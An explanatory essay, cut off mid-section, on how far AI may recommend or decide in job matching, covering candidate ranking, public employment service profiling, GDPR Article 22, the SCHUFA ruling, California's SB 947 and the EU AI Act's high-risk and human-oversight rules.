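# Recommending or deciding: how far AI can go in matching people to jobs while humans keep control

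## How people are matched to jobs and where software enters

Labour market matching is the process by which people looking for work and employers with vacancies find each other. It starts with a job description, continues through applications, screening and interviews, and ends with an offer. Job boards, recruitment agencies and public employment services all take part. Public employment services are state bodies that register unemployed people, refer them to vacancies and assign them to programmes such as training. Software now sorts people or vacancies at nearly all stages of matching.

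Software recommends when it produces an output, such as a score, a ranking or a proposed action, that someone else may accept or reject. It decides when it takes the step that changes what a person can get, such as an interview, a job, a referral to a vacancy or a place on a course.

Employers turned to software largely because they receive so many applications. Applying online takes jobseekers almost no effort, so the number keeps growing. *Artificial Intelligence and Labour Market Matching* (Broecke, 2023), a survey for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, draws on more than 200 sources and interviews with 23 people in the trade. It cites one estimate that a recruiter needs a full day to read 100 CVs and another that 75% to 80% of applications come from people without the right qualifications. A personnel adviser at a large manufacturer, sceptical of AI, told Broecke that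 with 100,000 applications "you can't realistically give every applicant a fair chance".

### Three kinds of matching

Job boards and public employment services suggest vacancies to jobseekers. Jobseekers can ignore the suggestions, but they bear most of the consequences, and they may not notice when a suitable vacancy is left out. Some of these tools compare the text of a vacancy with the person's profile and past clicks (content-based filtering). Others use what similar people clicked on (collaborative filtering). The Flemish employment service, VDAB, has a tool called Jobbereik, or "job reach", in which a user enters an occupation and the tool lists others that need similar skills, along with the skill gaps the user would have to close.

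Ranking candidates for employers differs because the recruiter uses the output, while the candidate (a jobseeker whom an employer is considering for a particular vacancy) is most affected by the result and usually doesn't see the list. The employer is also affected, through good or bad hires. Many tools rank candidates by how well they fit the job description and how closely they resemble people the employer chose before. Broecke describes online platforms for skilled workers that go beyond ranking. They automatically admit applicants with high scores and send those with low scores to a manager, who makes the final choice, so only a manager can reject an applicant.

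Public employment services also use software to work out which unemployed people should get help and what kind. A caseworker, the official who handles a jobseeker's case, uses the output, but the jobseeker bears the consequences. It is harder for jobseekers to ignore an employment service than a job board. When Broecke wrote, for example, every registered jobseeker in France had to draw up and follow a personal plan.

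*Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services* (Körtner and Bonoli, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of prediction. Statistical profiling estimates how long someone is likely to stay unemployed, so that caseworkers can reach those at risk early. Targeting estimates which programme would help a given person, which is much harder because the model has to predict that person's prospects under each programme. A person at high risk of long unemployment may still gain nothing from a computer course. Canada tried a targeting system and dropped it. The models often recommended the same programme for most clients, and different models gave sharply different results. Estimating effects also required grouping programmes into broad categories, but caseworkers wanted to know which particular course to pick.

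VDAB, the public employment service in Flanders, uses a profiling system that estimates each jobseeker's chance of finding a job within six months. The system sorts jobseekers into groups, which caseworkers telephone in order of priority. Caseworkers see the group but not the score, because VDAB does not want the score to influence their next steps. They first call people the model cannot score, often because their profiles are incomplete.

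### From a CV to a ranked list

A matching system first turns the vacancy into a set of requirements and the CV into a set of jobs, skills, qualifications and dates. It then maps both onto a common vocabulary so that "accountant" and "account specialist" can be matched. Some systems also infer what the person left out. VDAB's software, for example, infers a truck driving licence from a past job as a truck driver. Matching systems can make mistakes at this stage that are easy to miss later, such as turning an employer's mild preference into a strict requirement or treating a skill that the CV does not mention as one the person lacks.

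The next step is retrieval, a quick search that pulls a few hundred profiles from a database too large for a careful comparison of each one. Searching for exact words works well for rare certificates. Another method converts each text into a long list of numbers and looks for similar lists, which finds the same skill described in different words. Filters then remove people who fail a fixed condition such as location or the right to work. A slower model scores those who remain, the system ranks them, and the recruiter sees the top of the list. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment AI that codes 40 works in detail, Zhao and Wei (2026) point out that errors at an early stage limit every later stage. For example, even a perfect ranking cannot bring back a qualified person whom the retrieval step missed.

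What the score means depends on how the developers built it. In the usual method they take past records in which the outcome is known, estimate how that outcome relates to the other information in the records, and apply the result to new people. A single "match score" may therefore stand for any of four things:

- **Similarity** is how closely the CV resembles the vacancy.
- **Qualification** is evidence that the person meets criteria related to the job.
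- **Preference** is willingness, on either side: the candidate's to take the job, or the employer's to have the candidate.
- **Predicted response** is the chance that somebody clicks, applies, replies or sends an invitation.

A candidate's similarity to a job advertisement, qualifications for the job and willingness to take it can easily differ. Copying phrases from the advertisement makes a candidate more similar to it but no more qualified, and a well-qualified nurse may not want to work nights.

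Predicted response is the easiest of the four to collect data on and perhaps the easiest to misread. Zhao and Wei break the chance of an observed outcome, say an invitation to interview, into three factors:

P(invited) = P(shown the vacancy) × P(applies, if shown) × P(invited, if shown and applied)

In an invented example, two equally suitable jobseekers would each apply to a vacancy 20% of the time if they saw it, and half of those applications would lead to an invitation. If the site has a 50% chance of showing the vacancy to the first and a 5% chance of showing it to the second, their chances of an invitation are 5% and 0.5%. That tenfold gap comes entirely from what the site displayed, but a model trained on the invitations could learn it as a difference in suitability and widen it. For the same reason, a rise in clicks is weak evidence of better hiring. One talent-search system in the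 review raised its rate of conversion from clicks by 17.29% in a live test over nine working days, which Zhao and Wei accept as evidence only about behaviour on that platform.

### How much authority the software has

Zhao and Wei grade systems by the highest permission they have in the workflow. A system may observe, recommend, prepare an outside action (such as a message to a candidate) for a person to approve, or execute the action itself. Of the 40 works, 3 observe, 27 recommend, 8 prepare and 2 execute. The reviewers picked the works to show the range of the field, so these counts do not measure how common each level is in the market.

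The review codes who takes the employment decision on a separate scale, because a system can rank high on one scale and low on the other. The software may have no part in the decision, it may only recommend, a person may take the final decision, or the software may decide automatically, either at an intermediate step or at the end. An AI voice interviewer, for example, executes, because it talks to the candidate with no recruiter on the line. But in the field experiment that the review covers, human recruiters judged the interviews and chose whom to hire. None of the 40 works establishes that software can safely take the final employment decision.

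Companies can also reduce what software is permitted to do. The job site Indeed offered jobseekers a service, Apply For Me, that could send applications automatically. Citing feedback, Indeed has paused automatic sending and kept the mode in which the jobseeker reviews a draft before it goes out, which moves the software from executing back to preparing.

The use of AI has spread quickly among public employment services, though the surveys measure it differently. In a 2020 survey that Broecke cites, 12% of European services used AI for matching. By 2024, half of the services in OECD countries used AI for some purpose, most commonly matching, according to the OECD's *A new dawn for public employment services*. In *Trends in PES*, Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues (2026) report that 19 of 32 European services, or about 60%, use AI of any kind. A news item on the same report, the European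 Commission's *Trends in PES* (2026), gives 63% for profiling or matching alone. The two figures cannot both be right, but either is far above the 2020 level.

How much these systems decide is less clear. In Norway a computer suggests a category for each jobseeker and a counsellor must confirm it. Dutch counsellors may adjust the profile while talking to the client, and in Slovenia a trained adviser finalises the matches that the software proposes to employers. Estonia reports that its profiling and matching are both entirely digital, but an official could still make the final decision in a fully digital process. Finland already uses AI to match jobseekers to vacancies and expects to start using it in 2027 to assess how much support each person needs.

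Broecke's survey divides the obstacles to wider use into organisational and technological ones. The organisational ones include staff without analytical skills, records scattered across incompatible systems, and resistance from managers and employees. Small firms in particular hire too rarely to have enough data to train a model. The technological ones include doubts about robustness, bias, privacy and whether anyone can explain the results. Resistance among staff seems to depend partly on who decides. In one study Broecke cites, recruiters saw no threat to their jobs as long as a human had the final say.

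### Four hundred profiles for one vacancy

A person can have the final say and still decide very little. Suppose a firm advertises one job and uses software to search a database of CVs. The numbers below are invented.

| Step | People left | Excluded at this step | Who excludes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 400 | everyone else in the database | software |
| Ranking and display | 40 | 360 | software |
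| Choice of interviewees | 8 | 32 | recruiter |
| Hiring | 1 | 7 | manager |

The last row, which most people would call the decision, accounts for 7 of the 399 retrieved people who do not get the job, or less than 2%. The software eliminates 360 of them, or 90%, before anyone at the firm has read anything about them. The recruiter can override the ranking, meaning make a choice that differs from the recommendation, but only among the 40 people on the screen.

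If the recruiter rarely scrolls past the 40th profile, the cut at 40 determines who can get an interview. That makes it a decision in the sense given above, whether or not it legally amounts to material influence (an effect of software on the substance of a decision, whoever formally takes it). Formally, the software excludes nobody if the recruiter can scroll down to the 41st profile. But at 100 CVs a day, reading all 400 would take four days and reading 40 takes less than half a day, and saving that time is a large part of why the firm uses the software.

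The firm might not notice a bad cut either. If ten of the 360 were as good as the person it hired, the firm still made a sound hire, and the ten who lost out never learned of it. This system only recommends on the scale of permissions, but a coder using the scale of employment decisions could fairly call it human-final, because a manager hires, or automated at an intermediate step, because no person chose which 360 to cut.

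### What "beneficial" means, and four views of control

Vendors tend to advertise speed and savings. One, Skillate, says that its customers have seen a 40% fall in the cost of hiring, and Broecke, who found no independent estimates of how effective such tools are, advises taking figures of this kind with a grain of salt. In any case a cheaper process for the recruiter need not be a better one for anybody else. Matching is beneficial, in the sense used from here on, to the extent that it meets five conditions:

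- jobseekers find better jobs, or find jobs sooner;
- employers make sound hires;
- the system treats different groups of people fairly;
- jobseekers as a whole are no worse off, which rules out gains for some that come only from crowding out others (congestion);
- people have a real chance to refuse the system or contest its results.

No system is likely to do equally well on all five. Even the first involves a conflict, because the job someone can get soonest may be a poor one in the longer term. Körtner and Bonoli note that an employment service has to weigh speed against longer-term quality. They add that an accurate prediction does not help a jobseeker by itself. Somebody must use it to make a better choice, and a suitable vacancy or an effective programme must be available.

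People who broadly accept these aims still disagree about who should hold control. Some think software may advise without limit, provided that a person makes the decision. Others think a strong enough recommendation is already a decision, so the safeguards for decisions should apply to it no matter who gives final approval. A third group would let whoever is more accurate decide, even if that means software. A fourth would give control to jobseekers, who have the most to lose from a bad match and currently often have the least say in it.

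## The view that software may advise but a person must decide

On this view, software may score, rank and suggest without limit, as long as a person makes the decision. Trade unions and their allies in legislatures have pushed hardest for this view, mostly over firing rather than hiring. In California, state senator Jerry McNerney wrote two bills on the subject, SB 7 and SB 947, and called both the No Robo Bosses Act. *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives McNerney's case for the second bill: "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around."

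The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, wrote in a joint letter with privacy and technology groups that the bill would "prevent the outsourcing of decisions that impact workers' lives to machines" while leaving employers free to use the tools. The letter cites a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a CV-writing site, in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, such as raises and layoffs. A fifth of those managers, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, let AI make final decisions with no human input, though a survey of this kind is a rough guide at best.

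### Four arguments for a human decision

One argument is that when a firm turns someone down, a person should have to defend the choice, and nobody can question or discipline a ranking model. The argument holds even if people judge worse than software, because it concerns accountability rather than accuracy. Its weakness is that the employer is already legally responsible for what its software does. The penalties in SB 947, for example, fall on the employer, not on the manager who reviewed the case. Managers may look harder at a rejection they have to sign, but that is a claim about behaviour, which evidence could refute.

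Another argument is that people know things the data omit. The committee describes a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to rate the drivers' safety. The system marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and some drivers wrongly lost bonuses. The committee also cites the journalist Hilke Schellmann, who got consistently high scores from a hiring tool even though she answered its prompt by reading aloud an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German, which almost any human interviewer would have noticed.

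This argument holds only if reviewers who know more than the software use that knowledge well enough to correct bad recommendations more often than they spoil good ones. The committee quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that no technology can accurately predict people's social behaviour. Even if they are right, recruiters may not predict it any better, and only experiments on human reviewers can settle whether they do.

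Holders of the view also argue that employers owe rejected candidates reasons from someone who can change the result. A helpline worker who can only read out a score cannot help a candidate whose CV the software misread. Human accuracy matters less for this argument, because the reviewer sees only contested cases, often with new information from the candidate, and need not be more accurate than the software overall. But the reviewer must sometimes be able to tell a good complaint from a bad one, or the review would offer little more than courtesy. This argument also supports less than the full view, since a right to human review after a rejection by software would satisfy it.

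The last argument is that sorting people by machine alone insults them. Thomas Helbing's legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, ties the EU's rule to human dignity and explains that it protects a person from becoming the "mere object of a machine decision". On this reading, even a perfectly accurate system would wrong the applicants it rejected, because no person had considered them. But a tired recruiter who glances at a CV for ten seconds may not show the applicant more respect, and some applicants would surely prefer an accurate machine to a prejudiced manager.

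If people turned out to judge worse than software, the argument from missing facts would fail. The other three arguments could still hold, but following them would lead to worse hires and to jobs going to the wrong people. Their supporters would then have to say how much of this they would accept.

### Article 22 of the GDPR, step by step

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22, which Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* reproduces, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". European regulators read this as a general ban that applies whether or not the person objects.

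The word "solely" comes first. If a recruiter reads the software's recommendation, weighs other factors and then chooses, Article 22 does not apply. An employer cannot escape it by adding a person who routinely waves the outputs through. Europe's data protection authorities treat that as a solely automated decision in their joint guidelines, last revised in 2018, which the Spanish authority quotes in AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. (In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another firm relies on it decisively.)

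The decision must also have a legal effect or a similarly significant one. Refusing someone a benefit that the law grants has a legal effect. Refusing an interview usually doesn't change a candidate's legal rights, but it can be similarly significant. The regulators give as examples decisions that deny someone an employment opportunity, and the GDPR's preamble mentions online recruitment without human intervention. A job board that leaves a suitable vacancy out of its suggestions is a harder case, since the jobseeker can still search for the vacancy.

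Even when both conditions hold, software may decide alone in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Tighter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. A public employment service would most naturally rely on the second exception. Consent seems a doubtful basis in hiring, because jobseekers may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse.

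The contract exception is wider than it sounds. The regulators give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically find suitable candidates without a fully automated sift. They accept that the sift may be necessary to draw up a shortlist, but the employer would have to show that no effective, less intrusive method was available.

An employer that relies on contract or consent must let the candidate obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In these cases Article 22 lets software decide, with a person stepping in afterwards if the candidate asks. The view forbids this arrangement, and the argument from affront is hard to reconcile with it, at least where the number of applications is the only reason for the exception.

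### What regulators count as a real human role

AEPD sets out what a person needs to count as really involved in a decision. They must have the authority to change the outcome, so a prison officer who can alter neither a prediction of reoffending nor the parole decision based on it does not qualify. They need enough training to understand both the decision and the limits of the system. They need independence, which an employer can undermine by penalising disagreement or by having spent so much on the software that nobody wants to question it. They also need the means to do the job, including the relevant data, time, and a chance to step in before the decision takes effect.

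AEPD gives the example of someone who has to oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day. That person would have to read 21 pages a minute, which is not feasible. By the same arithmetic, a recruiter who reads 100 CVs in an eight-hour day has just under five minutes for each, which may be enough, but one who signs off 400 rejections in a four-hour afternoon has 36 seconds for each, which probably isn't.

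The Dutch authority published guidance on the same subject in July 2025. It expects human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). This expectation follows from the argument about missing facts.

These tests assess the reviewer's position and do little to measure results. AEPD warns about people who hardly ever question the software, but it doesn't specify what share of recommendations a reviewer should reject. An employer could meet every condition on paper with a reviewer who agrees every time, and an inspector would struggle to tell whether the reviewer agreed out of judgement or habit.

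### The British reform and the EU's unfinished one

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which removed the general ban. An employer with a lawful basis for using the data may now let software alone reject an applicant, without needing one of the three exceptions. The employer must tell the applicant about the decision and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A restriction much like the old one remains for decisions that use sensitive data.

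The Act also defines "solely" to mean without meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

For many British applicants, then, the law now guarantees human involvement only after a rejection. This largely answers the argument from reasons, provided applicants know they can ask. It does not answer the objection that an automated rejection is itself an affront.

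The European Commission proposed a smaller change in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would have made clear that software may decide alone under Article 22's conditions even where a person could have decided instead, making the contract exception easier to use. The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have had doubts. The change appears to be missing from a draft of their position that the digital rights network EDRi examined in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

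The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own when The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reported the vote, and the Council and Parliament must still negotiate a final text. A European Trade Union Institute study, covered in Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), concludes that the wider package proposed by the Commission would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used one of those rights, access to their own data, to defend themselves at work.

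### California: SB 7 and SB 947

SB 7, the broader of McNerney's two bills, covered hiring less fully than its reputation suggests. The version the legislature passed in September 2025, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), required employers to tell applicants if they used an automated system in hiring decisions for the job. An automatic reply or a line in the job posting would have been enough. The bill did not require a person to review rejections. Its human-review rule applied only to discipline, termination and deactivation (cutting off a worker's access to a platform such as a ride-hailing app).

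Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. He shared McNerney's concern about harm to workers but objected to the bill's limits on the use of customer ratings and to its "unfocused notification requirements" for firms that used even innocuous tools. He also wanted to see first how well the state's forthcoming privacy regulations worked (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

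McNerney came back with a narrower bill, and Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. **SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal, not hiring.** An applicant whom software screens out gets neither a notice nor a human review under it. For employees, the duties depend on how heavily the employer relied on the system's output, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026):

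| Employer's reliance on the output | Duty in a disciplinary or dismissal decision |
|---|---|
| Sole | The employer may not decide this way |
| Primary | A person must corroborate the decision; the employee gets a written notice and, on request, a description of their own data |
| Less than primary | No duty to corroborate or give notice |

The notice must state that a person reviewed the decision, and it must give a human contact. The employer must not use the output for the decision if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer cannot corroborate it.

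Much will depend on the meaning of "primarily", which the law does not define. An employer has an interest in describing its reliance as something less. But in an enforcement case, once the other side shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the output or that it followed the rules.

Corroboration may also be a weak check. The June 2026 version of the bill required the reviewer to investigate independently, but the enacted law lets the reviewer use either the data behind the output or other relevant information. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as a chronic absentee when the employee is on protected leave. A reviewer who rereads the timecards will find the same absences. The explanation is in the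 personnel file, which the law allows but does not require the reviewer to open.

The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors handle enforcement, and each violation carries a $500 civil penalty. Earlier versions also let workers sue, but legislators removed that right, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show.

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill. They warned of compliance costs and lawsuits, and argued that it would hold back tools that could reduce bias. The last point is the most serious objection to the view as a whole, because if managers are more biased than the software, requiring their involvement could make decisions less fair.

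### The steps before the last one

Even people who share the unions' aims can object that a rule about the last step does not cover the steps before it. In the earlier example, a firm retrieves 400 profiles for one vacancy. A manager makes the hire, so nobody could call it solely automated, but the software has already dropped 360 people. The manager has never heard of them, so cannot give them reasons or supply facts missing from their data. If being sorted by machine alone is an affront, they have suffered it. The arguments for a human decision are therefore also arguments against this process, which a rule about the last step would allow.

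The committee's analysis of SB 947 describes one such product, Harver, a hiring platform that lets employers score and rank candidates and set a cut-off. The bill's human-review rule would not have applied to that cut-off, even in the stricter June version.

Holders of the view can reply that each rejection is a decision about the person rejected, so a person should make every rejection, not only the final choice. Article 22 fits this reading fairly well. In the regulators' example of the employer with tens of thousands of applications, the automated sift needs an exception even though the firm has not yet chosen anyone from the shortlist. AEPD's conditions also support this reading, since the reviewer must be able to intervene before a result takes effect.

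This reply is strongest where software formally rejects people. It applies less well to a ranking, which formally excludes nobody. It also takes more time to follow in hiring than in dismissals. An employer dismisses people one at a time and has a personnel file on each, so having a person decide takes little extra time. In hiring, reviewing all 360 exclusions would use up the time that the software saves. The firm could instead have a person choose the cut-off and check a sample of the applicants below it. A person would then have decided the rule but not most of the cases, and neither of McNerney's bills settles whether that is enough.

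## The view that a strong recommendation is already a decision

People who hold this view care much more about how far an output shapes the result than about who signs it. If a bad score nearly always leads to a rejection, the score is in effect the decision to reject, and the safeguards for decisions should apply to it. This is so even if a manager chooses the cut-off and then approves 360 rejections in a batch. The strongest legal support for this view comes from a dispute about a loan.

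### A credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. It bases each score on the assumption that a person will behave like others with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

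OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, lost, and went to court in Wiesbaden. The judges there asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whether the scoring was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule against significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court answered that it was, if lenders used the score as the German judges had described.

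The Court considered three conditions. First, there had to be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include calculating a probability about someone. Second, the decision had to rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that the score did. Third, the decision had to affect OQ significantly. The Court relied on the German judges' finding that lenders draw strongly on the score and almost always refuse a loan when it is low.

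Most of the argument depends on what counts as the decision. The Court picked the score rather than the bank's refusal, and no human takes part in calculating a score. The bank's conduct then matters only as evidence of how much the score affects the borrower. If the Court had picked the refusal, any bank employee who weighed the file might have taken the case outside Article 22, because the process would no longer have been solely automated. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, noted that it was far from clear that a score could be a decision, and that the Court relied on the German judges' account of what lenders do.

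The Court read "decision" so broadly mainly because a narrower reading would leave a gap. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA arrived at it. A scoring company could then avoid Article 22 altogether by describing its work as preparation for somebody else's decision.

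Under the ruling, SCHUFA can still score people, but only if one of Article 22's exceptions applies, such as a national law that authorises the scoring and protects the people scored. The Court left the German judges to decide whether German law did this.

### From loans to jobs

A recruitment vendor can easily end up in SCHUFA's position. Suppose a vendor scores applicants for many employers, which rarely interview anyone who scores below 60. Under the Court's reasoning, the vendor's score may be the decision, even if a recruiter signs every rejection. The vendor would then need its own exception and would have to explain to applicants how the score works.

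It is much less clear how heavily the recruiter must rely on the score for it to count as a decision. Any tool worth buying will sometimes change a recruiter's mind. Lawmakers elsewhere have used other wording, such as New York City's test of whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision, but it is just as unclear how much influence that requires.

The Court's measure, refusal in almost all cases, can also mislead. In an invented example, a recruiter sees low scores for 100 applicants and rejects 98 of them. The scores added eight rejections if the recruiter would have rejected 90 without them, and none if the recruiter would have rejected the same 98 anyway. The files look the same in both cases, so measuring the scores' influence would require comparing choices made with and without them, which a court can seldom do afterwards.

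Courts have also begun to ask for evidence that a score led to a particular decision. In a case before Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a person wanted a credit agency to explain its scoring. A mail-order company had looked up the person's score in 2019. The lower court considered it enough that such scores are a decisive factor for the agency's clients. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment on 11 June 2026 because the lower court had not identified any actual decision about the person that was based on the score.

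Under the same approach, a candidate would have to show that a particular employer turned them down and relied heavily on the score. People who applied and got a rejection letter may be able to do this, but those whom a search of a CV database never retrieved would probably not know there was anything to ask about.

### The AI Act goes by purpose

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, avoids the need to measure influence in each case by listing uses of AI that it treats as high-risk. Companies that develop or use such systems must meet strict duties. The list includes systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

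On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for comment, which explain the list. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, the draft is the most detailed official statement of the view that a system's influence on a decision matters more than who formally signs it.

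According to the European Commission, human involvement does not affect whether a listed use is high-risk under the AI Act. The classification depends on the system's purpose, and a ranking tool's purpose is to rank candidates whether or not a recruiter approves the result. A developer therefore can't make the tool low-risk by writing in the manual that a person must decide. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

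The developer states a system's purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. This could matter a great deal for general-purpose assistants, since a recruiter can ask one to rank CVs. If the developer presents the assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its purpose. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the developer's own examples promote it. An employer can also take on the developer's duties by turning a tool sold for something else into one that selects candidates.

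None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the employment uses, and guides written before that summer may still give that date. The EU postponed it to **2 December 2027** in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026; Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The EU published the law on 24 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

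Some systems will have even longer to comply. The European Commission says that, under the transitional rules, a system already on the market before the cut-off date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include many used by employment services, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

### Four exemptions, and why most matching tools cannot use them

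A developer whose system is on the list can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3) of the Act. The reasoning is that some tools have no material influence on the decision. The developer makes this assessment itself, and any one of four conditions is enough:

- The tool performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data or finding duplicates.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a written assessment, without producing a substantially different result.
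- It compares finished assessments with earlier ones to detect inconsistencies, and nothing changes until a person has properly reviewed the case.
- It prepares for an assessment that has not yet begun, for example by indexing or linking documents.

The European Commission reads all four narrowly. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for is a procedural task, because the software does not assess the pupils. A tool that scores the applications, or labels some documents "useful" and others "less useful", goes beyond a procedural task. In an example about visa files, the software may scan, file and index documents but must not hide any or suggest what to do next.

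The European Commission regards a tool's role as decisive once it evaluates a particular case or recommends a result. In the Commission's view, a tool that informs someone's assessment is preparatory only if it supplies general information, such as the legal provisions and internal guidelines that bear on a benefits claim. Vendors are most likely to try the fourth condition, since nearly every recommendation comes before a human decision, but the Commission does not accept that this makes a recommendation preparatory.

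This view is close to the SCHUFA ruling but easier to apply, because it depends only on the type of output, whereas in SCHUFA it mattered that lenders actually followed the score. But a recommendation that recruiters ignored half the time would still count as decisive, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of the word.

Most recruitment tools, though, cannot avoid the high-risk category by meeting one of these conditions, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling here means what it does in data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, interests or reliability. This is much broader than the statistical profiling that employment services use, and it includes any scoring of a candidate's suitability. Grouping people by age or height does not necessarily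 count if no one draws conclusions from the groups.

A tool can be high-risk because it profiles recruiters, even if it doesn't profile candidates. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that checks whether recruiters are departing from the company's past hiring patterns. The tool stays high-risk because it also profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics, though it might otherwise have met the third condition.

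Dividing a product into small parts doesn't by itself exempt it either. If several modules together materially influence a decision about someone, the European Commission treats them as one system, and a module that would have been exempt alone loses its exemption. The same applies to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, for example when one agent searches for candidates, a second scores them and a third writes to the best. A module keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed or structure the output that influences the decision.

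This rule covers the early steps that a rule about the final decision misses. In the earlier example of one vacancy, a search retrieved 400 profiles and a model then picked the 40 that the recruiter saw. Both steps belong to the same high-risk system, because the search determines whom the model can rank. This holds even though the Act's preamble lists searching among preparatory tasks, which a vendor might cite to call the search exempt.

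Applied to common matching tools, the tests give roughly these results:

| Tool | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks candidates for a recruiter | High-risk | It evaluates candidates, which is profiling |
| Ranks candidates, or suggests vacancies from a jobseeker's profile, for an employment agency | High-risk | It serves recruitment and predicts suitability or interests |
| Copies details from a CV into fixed fields | Can be exempt | It changes only the format |
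| Schedules interviews with people a recruiter has chosen | Can be exempt | It makes no judgement about anyone |

The EU AI Act lists targeted job advertisements as a high-risk use, and suggesting vacancies based on someone's profile works in much the same way. It is the least obvious of the high-risk uses because the software rejects nobody. A plain keyword search that gives everyone the same results would not be targeted in this way.

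The exemption for reading CVs is also easy to lose. When the Flemish employment service's software infers from a past job that someone has a truck driving licence, it draws a conclusion about the person rather than just changing the CV's format. Even a tool that only copies information from CVs loses the exemption if its output is used to rank candidates. The same CV reader could therefore be exempt if a vendor sells it to firms whose recruiters read every application, but high-risk if the vendor builds it into a ranking product.

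For public employment services, another entry on the list may matter more than the one on employment. It covers systems that assess whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, including systems that private contractors run on an authority's behalf. Software that assesses claims for unemployment benefit clearly falls under this entry. It is less clear whether a place on a training course counts as an essential service.

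### What the duty of human oversight requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An employer that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

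Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to make each decision. A firm could let software reject applicants automatically and still comply, as long as trained staff watched the results and could reverse them. Article 22 of the GDPR also applies, and it might forbid the same arrangement.

Holders of the view can also point to the Act's separate duties on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and risk management. If an overseer approves everything without looking, these duties still give candidates some protection, while a rule that only requires a human decision gives them almost none.

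### The Austrian employment service's score

The longest legal test of this view concerns a system that Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed from 2016 to estimate jobseekers' prospects. Caseworkers were to use it in every case from 1 January 2021. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), the system calculated how likely a person was to be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. It used the person's age group, sex, country group, education, occupation, career history, health limitations and caring duties, as well as the state of the regional labour market and how long the case had been open. It then put the person into one of three groups, with high, medium or low prospects.

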